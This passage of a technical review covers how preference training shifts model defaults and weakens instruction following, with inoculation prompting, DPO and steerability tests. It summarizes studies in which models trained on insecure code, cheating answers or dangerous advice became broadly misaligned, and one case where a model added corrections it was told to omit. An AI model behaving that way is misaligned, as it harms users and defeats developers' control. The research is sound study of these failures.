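Now suppose training continues until 95% of answers are long, a log-odds of about 3. Training on the neutral prompt has to raise the log-odds by 3, so $a$ and $g$ each rise by 1.5. Training on "be detailed" starts at a log-odds of 2 and has to add only 1. With this prompt the log-odds also depend on $b$, the response to instructions, so $a$, $b$ and $g$ each rise by a third.

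| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Long answers, no instruction | Long answers, "be brief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The same | 95% | 73% |
| Neutral | Different | 82% | 38% |
| "Be detailed" | Different | 58% | 12% |

Changing the prompt between training and testing lowers the figure from 95% to 82%, and using a prompt that explains the long answers lowers it further to 58%. The response to "be brief" returns to its original level because $a$ and $b$ rose by the same amount and cancel under that instruction. The toy model suggests that inoculation protects steerability even better than it protects the default, if the model treats "be brief" as the exact opposite of "be detailed".

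Wichers and colleagues derive a similar prediction for any trait that can be scored. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the trait's level under an ordinary prompt before and after training, $T_s$ its level under the inoculation prompt before training, and $T^*$ its level in the training answers. Then

$$T_1 - T_0 = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. It corresponds to the share of the rise that goes into $a$. If the inoculation prompt alone already brings the trait up to $T^*$, the right side is zero and the default shouldn't move.

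The researchers estimated $k$ by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits at once, such as playful and brief. Over 32 comparisons, $k$ was consistently close to 1, falling a little for large changes, so nearly all of the change spread to the ordinary prompt. This supports the view that training shifts the default everywhere. But the two prompts differed by only one adjective ("Write a brief response" and "Write a response"), so this was close to the easiest possible case for spread.

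In the same experiment, inoculating against brevity barely reduced how playful the model became, but inoculating against playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

If the mechanism is right, prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training should also inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 base model, none of the inoculation prompts produced any cheating before training, but some worked very well in training. The simple account doesn't predict this result, although a base model may understand an instruction without obeying it. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's habit of agreeing with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning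 with "Respond".

Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly by giving a prompt a new meaning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under the system prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they used "You are a helpful assistant" for this second stage instead, it switched to German under the Bob prompt too. If they skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading. This last comparison is slightly imperfect, since a model that never learned that Bob speaks Spanish has no Spanish habit to preserve. A second version, in which Alice used capital letters, worked only partly.

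### What changes under DPO and reinforcement learning

The derivation for SFT doesn't carry over to DPO. With only two possible answers, the DPO loss depends on how far the log-odds have moved from their value in the reference model, $z_{\text{ref}}$. For a pair in which the long answer wins,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial z} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

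At the first step the model is identical to its reference, so $z = z_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is $\sigma(0)$, or one half, under both the neutral prompt and "be detailed". DPO does not lower the weight to account for the prompt's own effect, even though "be detailed" already makes the long answer 88% likely.

DPO and SFT also end at different points. With the mild preference used earlier and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO optimum raises the log-odds by 3 from wherever they started. Training under "be detailed" raises $a$, $b$ and $g$ by 1 each. Under a different prompt with no instruction, the model then writes a long answer 73% of the time, compared with 58% after inoculated SFT and 82% after training under a neutral prompt. Under "be brief", it still writes one 12% of the time. Inoculation should therefore protect the default less under DPO than under SFT, but still protect obedience to the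 opposite instruction. This result is derived from a toy model, not an experiment, and assumes that the labels favour the long answer equally strongly under both prompts.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the slope of the expected reward is $P(\text{long})\,(1-P(\text{long}))$ times the reward gap, so adding "be detailed" to the prompt lowers the initial slope from 0.25 to 0.10 times the gap. With the penalty, the optimum is the same as under DPO, but a run that stops early may not reach it.

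*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes a reinforcement learning experiment in which a language model judge rewarded dangerous advice on finance, health and extreme sports. Under generic system prompts, the trained model gave misaligned answers to nearly all questions, including unrelated ones. Inoculation prompts that described a misaligned assistant greatly reduced this, though in at least one run the misalignment still spread to ordinary prompts.

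A second test also rewarded answers for satisfying precise constraints, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The models became steadily better at following such constraints with or without the inoculation prompt, while inoculation limited the spread of the dangerous advice. The spread of a trait during reinforcement learning therefore depends on the prompt's description of it, and a single training run can spread one trait while largely containing another.

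### An explanation or just a different prompt

Riché and Warncke's results with irrelevant prompts suggest that some of the benefit of inoculation comes merely from changing the prompt, though how much is disputed.

Both of the original papers tested irrelevant prompts as controls, which had much less effect. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled their effective prompt but said only that users often ask for code, without mentioning errors. It didn't reduce misalignment, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Wichers and colleagues tried instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#", which performed much worse than instructions to cheat. They also found that prompts asking the model to praise the user reduced its praise but generally not its agreement with wrong answers, whereas a mere change of prompt should have affected both.

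Riché and Warncke, by contrast, found a moderate effect from irrelevant prompts with insecure code. They used fairly weak models, which may explain the difference, but no experiment has settled whether it does.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is partly a reply to this criticism. It applies inoculation to three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them pretrained on text chosen to encourage good behaviour. Strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3% in all three models, and prompts that named the trait worked better than placebo prompts.

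More tellingly, some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the prompt were only a trigger, including it should have brought back all of the misalignment. This suggests that a good inoculation prompt both reduces how much the model learns and ties what it learns to a context. But Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which the training prompt brought the behaviour back almost every time. Both effects are probably real, and their sizes vary with the model and the data.

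### Giving a new token a meaning

An inoculation prompt made of ordinary words overlaps with prompts that users might write. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests whether an invented token can avoid this overlap. Because the token starts with no meaning, the model has to learn one before the token can explain anything.

The researchers continued pretraining a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a quarantine mode, marked by a new token, and behave well elsewhere. They then taught the model to chat and gave it supervised fine-tuning on dangerous advice, under system prompts that placed it in this mode. Without the token, it gave dangerous advice on 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment,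 the rates were 17% and 41%.

This comparison keeps the wording of the training prompts constant, so it is good evidence that what a model has learned about a prompt affects how far its training spreads. The topic of the documents mattered less than one might expect. A model whose documents described an AI that, in quarantine mode, related everything to baking also became less misaligned than the models without documents, though the reduction was generally smaller than with documents about unsafe behaviour.

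The new token also didn't fully confine the dangerous advice to prompts that contained it. The rate of dangerous advice rose from 21% to 38% when the test prompt described "an AI assistant in sandbox mode" without the token, and to 51% with "quarantine mode". These prompts had no such effect before the training on dangerous advice. Overall, the method did not beat ordinary inoculation prompts, and it worked poorly in a smaller model from the same family.

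Similar leaks occur with ordinary inoculation prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a suppressed behaviour returns most strongly under prompts whose hidden states are most similar to those of the inoculation prompt. Hidden-state similarity predicts these leaks better than text similarity does, and a developer could use it to look for risky prompts before release.

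### Variety, explanation and the source of the answers

A trained behaviour spreads more when the training examples rephrase a fixed prompt, because the model relies less on the exact wording as a cue. Adding examples of normal behaviour limits the spread, but only if the model can easily tell their prompts from the ones that train the behaviour. Real post-training includes a lot of such data, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for real post-training. The rates of emergent misalignment therefore probably overstate how much one narrow dataset would change a commercial assistant.

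How well the prompt explains the answers matters at least as much. A fixed neutral prompt gives no reason why the longer answer won. Adding "be detailed" to comparisons that favour long answers would supply one. But it can be hard to write a prompt that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) finds that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the harmful behaviour they describe, perhaps because the untrained model refuses. Of the ten rephrasings it tested, a request to play a wicked advisor worked best.

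Training with a prompt that misdescribes the answers can damage instruction following. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on polite Reddit replies under an instruction to be very mean, and its score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, fell. In effect, the model was trained to ignore an instruction. Training on correct code under an instruction to cheat did no such harm, possibly because the Qwen 2 base model hardly followed that instruction before training. A developer who adds explanatory prompts to preference data therefore needs to check that the preferred answers fit them.

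Narrow training may spread less when a model learns from its own answers than from another model's. When a prompt tells a model to cheat and it does, the prompt probably caused the cheating, so rewarding it should mainly strengthen the link between that prompt and cheating. Another model's answers don't reflect such a link in the model being trained, so training has to create the behaviour and may tie it to anything in the context. The evidence for this is thin. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the misalignment that the inoculation prompt brought back, but the same approach didn't help Qwen3-32B. Preference datasets often consist of answers from several other models, so DPO on such data would miss any benefit.

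## Whether the lost response is erased or overridden

A model that answers "be brief" with a long essay may no longer respond to the instruction, or it may still respond but lean so strongly toward long answers that the essay is long anyway. In the worked example, $b$ has shrunk to zero in the first case, while in the second $b$ is intact but a large $a$ outweighs it. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which has happened, because a firmer instruction can't help a model that has stopped responding to instructions.

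### The recognition test

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the response was erased or overridden in models they had trained toward one side of a cultural disagreement. They call these "can't" and "won't" failures, respectively. In their recognition test, the model is given a principle, a question and two possible actions, and is asked which action fits the principle better. The model is told explicitly that it isn't being asked for its own preference. A question counts as recognized only if the model matches the right action to each of the two opposing principles. If the model recognizes the right actions but doesn't choose them when told to follow the principles, the failure is a "won't".

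Before training, Llama 3.1 recognized both actions on 76% of held-out questions. After SFT, when its steerability had almost disappeared, it recognized both on only 11%. Steerability and recognition often declined at similar rates during training with SFT, DPO and RLHF. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. The model seemed to recognize the action an instruction called for but not take it on only a small share of questions. Dierking and colleagues conclude that lost steerability mostly goes together with a failure to recognize what the instruction calls for.

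Failing the recognition test is weaker evidence of a "can't" than it seems. The recognition question also requires the model to pick one of the same two actions, so a strong lean toward one action can spoil that answer too. Suppose each principle still shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the action it favours, but training has added 5 toward the trained action. The trained action then wins under both principles, with log-odds of 7 and 3. The model fails the test even though switching principles still moves the probability of the trained action between 95% and 99.9%. A model with no response to the principles would fail in the same way. Comparing the log-odds under the two principles, instead of counting which action wins, would distinguish the two models.

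The replication on Pew survey questions also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Before training, Llama recognized which answer matched a stated group on only 13% of political questions, yet it was steerable on 46%. SFT raised recognition to 33%, but steerability fell. A model can evidently pass the steering test on questions where it fails the recognition test, so a model that fails the recognition test may still be able to tell what an instruction requires.

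*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes what looks like a clearer case of a response being overridden rather than erased. Models were asked to summarize documents containing claims that conflict with scientific consensus, and to report the contents without correcting them. One summary of a document about genes and intelligence added that the document's conclusion oversimplifies the science. In an example about the MMR vaccine, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was to summarize. The paper attributes such failures to priorities learned in alignment training that override an instruction the model has understood. However, these are selected examples, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what produced its answer.

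### How the response came back

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models further on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability on held-out questions both passed 90% after a few updates and ended at 94% and 95%, respectively. The models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. When they answered in their own words, their compliance with steering instructions averaged 6.63 out of 7, up from 6.28 before any training.

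Some models had side effects that don't show up in these averages. One of the twelve kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave a usable free-text answer only 21% of the time. Seven put less than a fifth of their probability on the letters A and B. In the other five, which kept at least half of it there, steerability still averaged 95%.

The additional training contained no steering prompts, but Dierking and colleagues warn that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording. Both contain a principle, a question and two possible actions. Some of the recovery may therefore be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. The free-text prompts look less like the training questions, so their results are better evidence of a broader recovery, but the results exclude the malformed answers.

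The fast recovery suggests that SFT hadn't destroyed the ability to use a principle. If the necessary features were still in the network, a few updates could change how much they influenced the answer, whereas rebuilding them should take longer. But Llama is a capable model and might learn a simple matching task quickly even if none of the old ability remained. The tuned models also became more steerable than the original (95% against 88%, and 66% against 46% on the political survey questions), so the tuning did more than restore what they had lost. A fairer test would measure how fast a similar model without the ability learns it, or try to restore the ability with data that doesn't teach it.

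### Recovery without teaching the lost skill

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) includes a control of this kind for mathematical reasoning. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 95% of test problems after SFT on 579 worked solutions, each seen about eight times. Twenty updates of SFT on unrelated everyday instructions, at three times the learning rate, cut this to 59%. A comparison model trained on more solutions, each seen once, lost no accuracy.

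Prompting helped only partly. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped too early closed 41% of the gap to the comparison model. Five updates on new worked solutions closed 98% of it. Those solutions could have been teaching mathematics again, so Sheikh also tried twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning and contained almost no mathematics. They closed 98% of the gap too, which means that most of the mathematical ability had survived. (Sheikh used LoRA, so survival was more likely than in training that alters every weight.)

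The equivalent control for steerability would be to take a model trained toward individualism and tune it on recognition questions about something else, such as deference to authority. If it then followed collectivist principles again, relearning would be a poor explanation. Dierking and colleagues tuned each model on the same cultural dimension as before, so their experiment can't rule out relearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the model would follow collectivist principles again, because it finds that fine-tuning on unrelated data can bring back an erased concept, mostly by reversing the weight change that erased it.

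An ability that survives at first may still disappear later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then trained them further with SFT on sequences that contained only some of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But when those expansions appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still used them almost optimally to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

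In the grammar experiments, the time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the underlying ability decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. If preference training behaves similarly, a developer who uses a low learning rate can change a default with less risk to the abilities behind it. Luo and colleagues attribute the ability's decay to accumulated noise in the updates, and found that a penalty pulling the weights toward their original values delayed or prevented it.

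### Amplifying the system prompt

If a model's response to an instruction survives but is too weak, making it stronger should restore obedience without any training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this while the model writes. For each token they run the model twice, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run produces logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. With $\ell_{\text{sys}}$ and $\ell_{\text{def}}$ for the two sets of logits, the next token comes from

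$$\text{softmax}\big(\ell_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{sys}} - \ell_{\text{def}})\big)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary generation. A larger $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever difference the system prompt makes.

In the worked example, this can succeed only if the instruction still changes the log-odds. With $a=3$ and $b=2$, "be brief" lowers the log-odds of a long answer from 3 to 1, and the model still writes one 73% of the time. Amplifying this change of −2 with $\alpha=1$ lowers the log-odds to −1 and the rate to 27%, and $\alpha=2$ lowers the rate to 5%. If $b$ were zero, there would be no change to amplify, and the model would write a long answer 95% of the time at any $\alpha$.

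Dong and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models. In the most relevant test, they told each model to play a student who is bad at mathematics, which goes against its training to answer correctly.

| Model | Weak student, $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | IFEval, $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
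| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

(The weak-student columns give the percentage of problems solved, so lower means more obedient. The IFEval columns give strict accuracy, so higher is better.)

Qwen2.5 14B solved 91% of the problems when told to play a weak student and 92.5% when told to play a strong one. At $\alpha=1$, it solved 31.5% as the weak student but still solved 90% as the strong one, so the drop wasn't just a general loss of ability. At $\alpha=2$, its score as the strong student fell to 75.5%, a sign of more general damage.

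The gains on IFEval were much smaller. At $\alpha=1$ they averaged 3.1 points across the five models (the paper's text gives 5.2, which doesn't match its table), and more than half of the total came from Llama. At $\alpha=2$ four of the five models did worse than without amplification. On Qwen2.5 7B, amplification also reduced paraphrase sensitivity. The range of strict accuracy across five wordings of the system prompts fell from 7 points at $\alpha=0$ to 3.6 at $\alpha=1$.

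Amplification can also exaggerate the wrong part of an instruction. When Llama was told to answer only questions in an assigned field, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased its refusals of outside questions from 18% to 61%, but it also reduced its acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 73%. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Llama refused 44% of outside questions and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones.

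These results are good evidence that models can retain a response to an instruction they mostly disobey. They don't show that preference training weakened the response, because Dong and colleagues didn't compare the models with earlier checkpoints.

### The same attention heads with different weights

Another approach is to compare a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, before and after post-training. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) does this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, using prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Some heads push the model toward the answer in the prompt, and others toward the answer it learned in training. Tuning could rewire this circuit by making different heads important, or gate it by changing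 how much influence the same heads have.

| Model | One false sentence, base | Tuned | Longer false passage, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

(The entries are how often the model gave the false answer from the prompt.)

The tuned models relied much less on a single false sentence, but the circuit was largely unchanged. The base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads, and only two or three heads per model family switched from favouring one source to the other. The connections between heads changed more, though not enough for Pandere and colleagues to call it rewiring. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the rate of false answers by 83 percentage points in the base Gemma and by 34 in the tuned one, which eliminated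 nearly all of the tuned model's remaining false answers. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

This fits the idea that tuning overrides a response without erasing it. So does the finding that longer passages restored almost all of the models' reliance on the prompt. But those passages repeated the false answer several times, so the effect may not come from the extra evidence. The study tested only short factual answers from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, without a chat template or system prompt. Following an instruction to argue for an unpopular view may depend on other parts of the network. The tuned models had also been through all of post-training, so the change can't be attributed to preference training in particular.

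Fine-tuning can also shift the weighting the other way, toward what the prompt states. *The Culture Within* (2026) used SFT to teach models about social norms, with prompts that named only a country. The models improved on prompts of that kind, by 11.8 points in Llama's case. But when a prompt stated a false norm, they resisted it less often than before, only 4 to 15% of the time. The paper attributes the failure to how the models weigh a stated norm, not to what they know. Training on prompts that leave something out therefore doesn't always teach a model to ignore it when it appears.

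### Steering OLMo 3 at each training stage

None of these comparisons isolates the preference stage. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) comes closer by using the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but it steers internal representations instead of using prompts. The method trains a small add-on that shifts the model's activations toward or away from honesty, then tests whether the model's answers to moral dilemmas change accordingly. The score rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with changes in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions.

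| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The steerability score fell after DPO in both branches and recovered only in the final reasoning model. Clark suggests that safety-focused training makes a model harder to steer, while reasoning training preserves more flexibility. But all the scores are low compared with the 31.2 that the same method scored on Gemma 3 1B, where results typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. The OLMo 3 base model scored 0, so low steerability by this measure can't be due to preference training alone. A model could also resist internal steering and still follow written instructions, or the reverse.

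### Choosing a repair

A stronger instruction is the easiest repair to try, and it can work if the model still responds to instructions. But firmer wording may add little. Dierking and colleagues already told their models in the multiple-choice steering prompt that any inconsistent answer was wrong, and the prompt still failed. The models complied better in free text, so asking for prose may help more than a firmer instruction.

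A developer with access to the model's logits can next try amplifying the system prompt, which roughly doubles the computation. This can also help diagnose the problem. If a moderate $\alpha$ restores the requested behaviour, the response was not erased. If it doesn't, the response may have been erased, or it may be too small to amplify without damaging the rest of the answer.

Brief retraining can help in either case, though it may need different data. If a trained default overrides the response, a few examples may be enough, even if they cover only part of what the model has stopped doing. If the response has been erased, the examples have to teach it again across the topics and formats users need. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) proposes a repair that needs no data. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and separates the part of the change that carries the new task from a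 part that looks like noise. The paper tests this on lost capabilities, such as a medical model's mathematics. The method might undo the slow, noise-driven decay Luo and colleagues describe, but a strong trained default is probably in the part it keeps.

New preference data is the more thorough solution, because comparisons in which the better answer depends on the instruction can strengthen a weak response or rebuild a missing one. The DPO runs with length instructions are an example. But a later round of training could weaken the response again. In Sheikh's experiments, mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler version of the later training prevented the damage. Developers could keep some comparisons with contrary instructions in every later stage, though the share needed to protect steerability may be different.

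## How to test a model for preferences that ignore context

A developer can check the data, the reward model and the trained model for a preference that ignores instructions. The data checks take the least effort and should come first, because they show which instructions the later tests need to cover. The example here is again length, but the same steps work for tone, formatting or political stance.

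### Auditing the data and the reward model

The audit starts by counting the comparisons whose prompts mention length and how often the preferred answer does what the prompt asks. Suppose 150 of 10,000 comparisons have prompts that ask for a short answer, and the longer answer wins in 60 of them. Training on this data would teach a model very little about requests for brevity, and 40% of the relevant comparisons would teach it to ignore them.

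An answer-only classifier shows how well the preference labels can be predicted without the prompts. The developer trains one classifier on pairs of answers alone and another on the same pairs with their prompts, then compares their accuracy on new questions. If the answer-only classifier is right 74% of the time and the other 75%, the prompt barely improves prediction, so preference training would probably do little to teach the model to use it.

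The comparison can understate how much prompts matter. An answer often reveals its prompt (a reply that opens with "In one sentence" probably answers a request for brevity), so the answer-only classifier may be using the instruction indirectly. A weak classifier may also fail to use prompts that matter, as happened with the small reward model trained on reversed pairs. The count helps check for both problems.

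The developer next uses the reward model to score the same answers under different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score each answer under its own prompt, three paraphrases of that prompt, one generic instruction and some unrelated prompts. The paraphrases show how much of any change in score comes from wording alone. The most useful swap for testing instructions, which they don't include, is the same question with the opposite request. The developer takes a long and a short answer, scores both under "be detailed" and "be brief", and checks whether the gap between their scores reverses. A developer who uses DPO can train a small reward model on the same data for the audit.

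### Retraining without the instruction

If the data do contain instructions about length, the developer can delete them and train again, keeping everything else the same. If the two trained models follow "be brief" equally well, training made no use of the instructions. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with images, training Bunny with and without them.

As with Bunny, an equal result means little unless training clearly changed the models. Repeating the original run with a different random seed shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If the data contain no instructions about length, there is nothing to delete, so the developer can go straight to testing the model.

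### Choosing the test prompts

The main test compares the model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training. Each question appears with no length instruction, with "be detailed" and with "be brief", and each version is run with and without the training prompt. The answers given without a length instruction show the model's default length, and the difference between the "be detailed" and "be brief" answers shows how much it responds to the instruction. Comparing answers with and without the training prompt shows whether the preference has become tied to that prompt.

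Every version also needs several wordings as a control. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* ran questions through 12 templates with the same meaning, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and found that the template typically affected the model's logits more than the question did. If switching from "be detailed" to "be brief" changes behaviour no more than switching from "be brief" to "keep it short", the model isn't responding to the meaning of the instruction. Five wordings of each version make 30 prompts per question, so 200 questions require 6,000 answers before training and 6,000 after.

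A preference may disappear when one prompt replaces the training prompt but survive when another does. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used four kinds of prompt for the clean examples in their training data, and the same four would make a good test set. The first kind is neutral and includes 48 variants of a general assistant prompt, the standard "You are a helpful assistant." and no system message. The second consists of short factual statements unrelated to the trait. The other two ask for the opposite behaviour, either in positive terms or by directly negating the training prompt. The negated prompts can reveal whether a model reacts to the words of the training prompt but ignores the "never" in front of them.

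The prompt format has to be the same when testing the model before and after training. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes the way models use what they internally represent. In an early comparison, the fine-tuned model got its chat template and the base model got plain text. SFT seemed to have reversed the model's use of one internal direction, but the reversal disappeared once both models got the same plain prompt.

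Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on where the instruction appears. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewrote IFEval to put the constraints in the system prompt and the task in the user's message. They found that models that follow constraints in the user's message do not always follow them in the system prompt. A developer should test instructions in the position that real users and customers will use, and ideally in both.

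### Separating the default from the response

Two numbers summarize the results. Let $z_+$ be the log-odds of a long answer under "be detailed" and $z_-$ the log-odds under "be brief". Then

$$D = \frac{z_+ + z_-}{2}, \qquad S = z_+ - z_-$$

$D$ is the lean toward long answers that remains when the two instructions cancel out. $S$ is how far the log-odds move when the instruction changes from one to the other. In the earlier worked example, $D$ is the general lean $a$, plus $g$ if the training prompt is present, and $S$ is $2b$.

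*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures for activation steering. It defines a model's propensity as the difference in logits between two completions, and its steerability as the slope of average propensity against steering strength. The slope measures how responsive the model is to steering, whatever its initial preference.

Consider a model that starts at $D=0$ and $S=4$, and two ways preference training might change it:

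| Model | $D$ | $S$ | "Be detailed" | "Be brief" | "Be brief", twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Default shifted | 3 | 4 | 99% | 73% | 27% |
| Default shifted, response weakened | 3 | 1 | 97% | 92% | 88% |

(The percentages are the probability of a long answer. An instruction twice as strong moves the log-odds twice as far from $D$.)

The two trained models have different faults and need different repairs, even though both usually write a long answer when told to be brief. Doubling the strength of the instruction gets a short answer from the shifted model 73% of the time, but from the weakened model only 12% of the time.

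$D$ and $S$ also connect the test to the audit of the reward model. At the optimum, $D$ rises by the average of the reward gaps under the two instructions divided by $\beta$, and $S$ changes by their difference divided by $\beta$. If the reward model scores the long answer 0.3 higher under both instructions and $\beta$ is 0.1, $D$ rises by 3 and $S$ stays the same, exactly as in the shifted model.

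A reward model could produce the weakened model this way only if it preferred the long answer by 0.45 under "be brief" but by just 0.15 under "be detailed", which would be very odd. If the audit finds equal gaps and $S$ still falls, the objective probably isn't the cause. The drop may have spread from updates on other prompts, or it may be part of a more general decline in the model.

### Why percentages mislead

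In the worked example, a shift in the default alone cut the effect of switching instructions from 76 percentage points to 26. The effect was only 5 points in the weakened model, so it fell sharply in both models, although $S$ fell in only one. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%, so the same change in log-odds moves them less near those limits. A rise of 1 in the log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%.

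Users care how often they get the short answer they asked for, so a developer should report that percentage. But it is a poor guide to what training changed inside the model, so the developer should also report a measure of that change.

Near the extremes, a few sampled answers can change log-odds a lot. The log-odds are 4.6 if 198 of 200 answers are long, 5.3 if 199 are, and infinite if all 200 are. With 200 answers per instruction, the standard error of $S$ is about 0.9 for the shifted model and 0.5 for the weakened one. That is precise enough to tell these two models apart but not to detect a drop in $S$ from 4 to 3. Most of the uncertainty about the shifted model comes from the instruction "be detailed", which would produce only one or two short answers in 200.

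One solution is to strengthen the instruction against the trained preference so that the share of long answers returns to the middle of the range. Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a prepared long answer and a prepared short one, which gives a log-odds for each question without sampling noise. The long answer has a much lower total probability because it has more tokens, so only *changes* in the log-odds between instructions or checkpoints are meaningful. The model might also never write either answer itself.

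### How many questions a test needs

Suppose one model follows an instruction 90% of the time and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\,(0.85)(0.15)} + 0.84\sqrt{(0.9)(0.1) + (0.8)(0.2)}\right)^2}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 200$$

independent test items. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 435.

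Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so ten answers to each of 20 questions provide less information than 200 independent answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. It is better to add more questions than to sample more answers to each. Testing both models on the same questions also helps, since the developer can then compare them question by question.

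Variation between training runs also adds error, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. In their own training experiments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five models per condition, with the same starting weights and data order across conditions, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling prompts and seeds together. This is a good standard for any claim that one kind of training data harms steerability more than another.

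### What published measures report

Most published measures of steerability mix a model's default behavior with its response to instructions. Applying them to the three models in the table above is the simplest way to see this.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, describe a model by its profile, the distribution of scores its answers receive on traits such as conscientiousness. They add a number $k$ of statements to the system prompt, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." They then show the model another statement and ask whether it is something the model would say. Their steerability index in the negative direction is

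$$\gamma^-_k = \frac{W(p, \tilde p^-) - W(p^-_k, \tilde p^-)}{W(\tilde p^+, \tilde p^-)}$$

where $p$ is the profile without steering, $p^-_k$ the profile after $k$ statements, and $\tilde p^+$ and $\tilde p^-$ the most extreme profiles possible in each direction. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is therefore the share of the whole range that the model moved.

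With only long and short answers, the index toward short answers is the drop in the probability of a long answer between the neutral prompt and "be brief". It is 0.38 before training, 0.22 in the shifted model and 0.03 in the weakened one. The index distinguishes the two trained models, but it falls by almost half in the shifted model even though that model's response to instructions is intact. The index toward long answers works less well. It is 0.04 in the shifted model and 0.02 in the weakened one, because both already write long answers 95% of the time by default and that probability can rise by at most 0.05.

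Miehling and colleagues recognise that the index depends on the baseline. They tested six models and found that many had defaults far from neutral and were easier to steer in one direction than the other. The most useful part of their method is varying $k$, which shows how behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. A curve that keeps rising as statements are added would suggest that a firmer prompt can override the default, while one that flattens early at a low level would suggest a weak response to steering.

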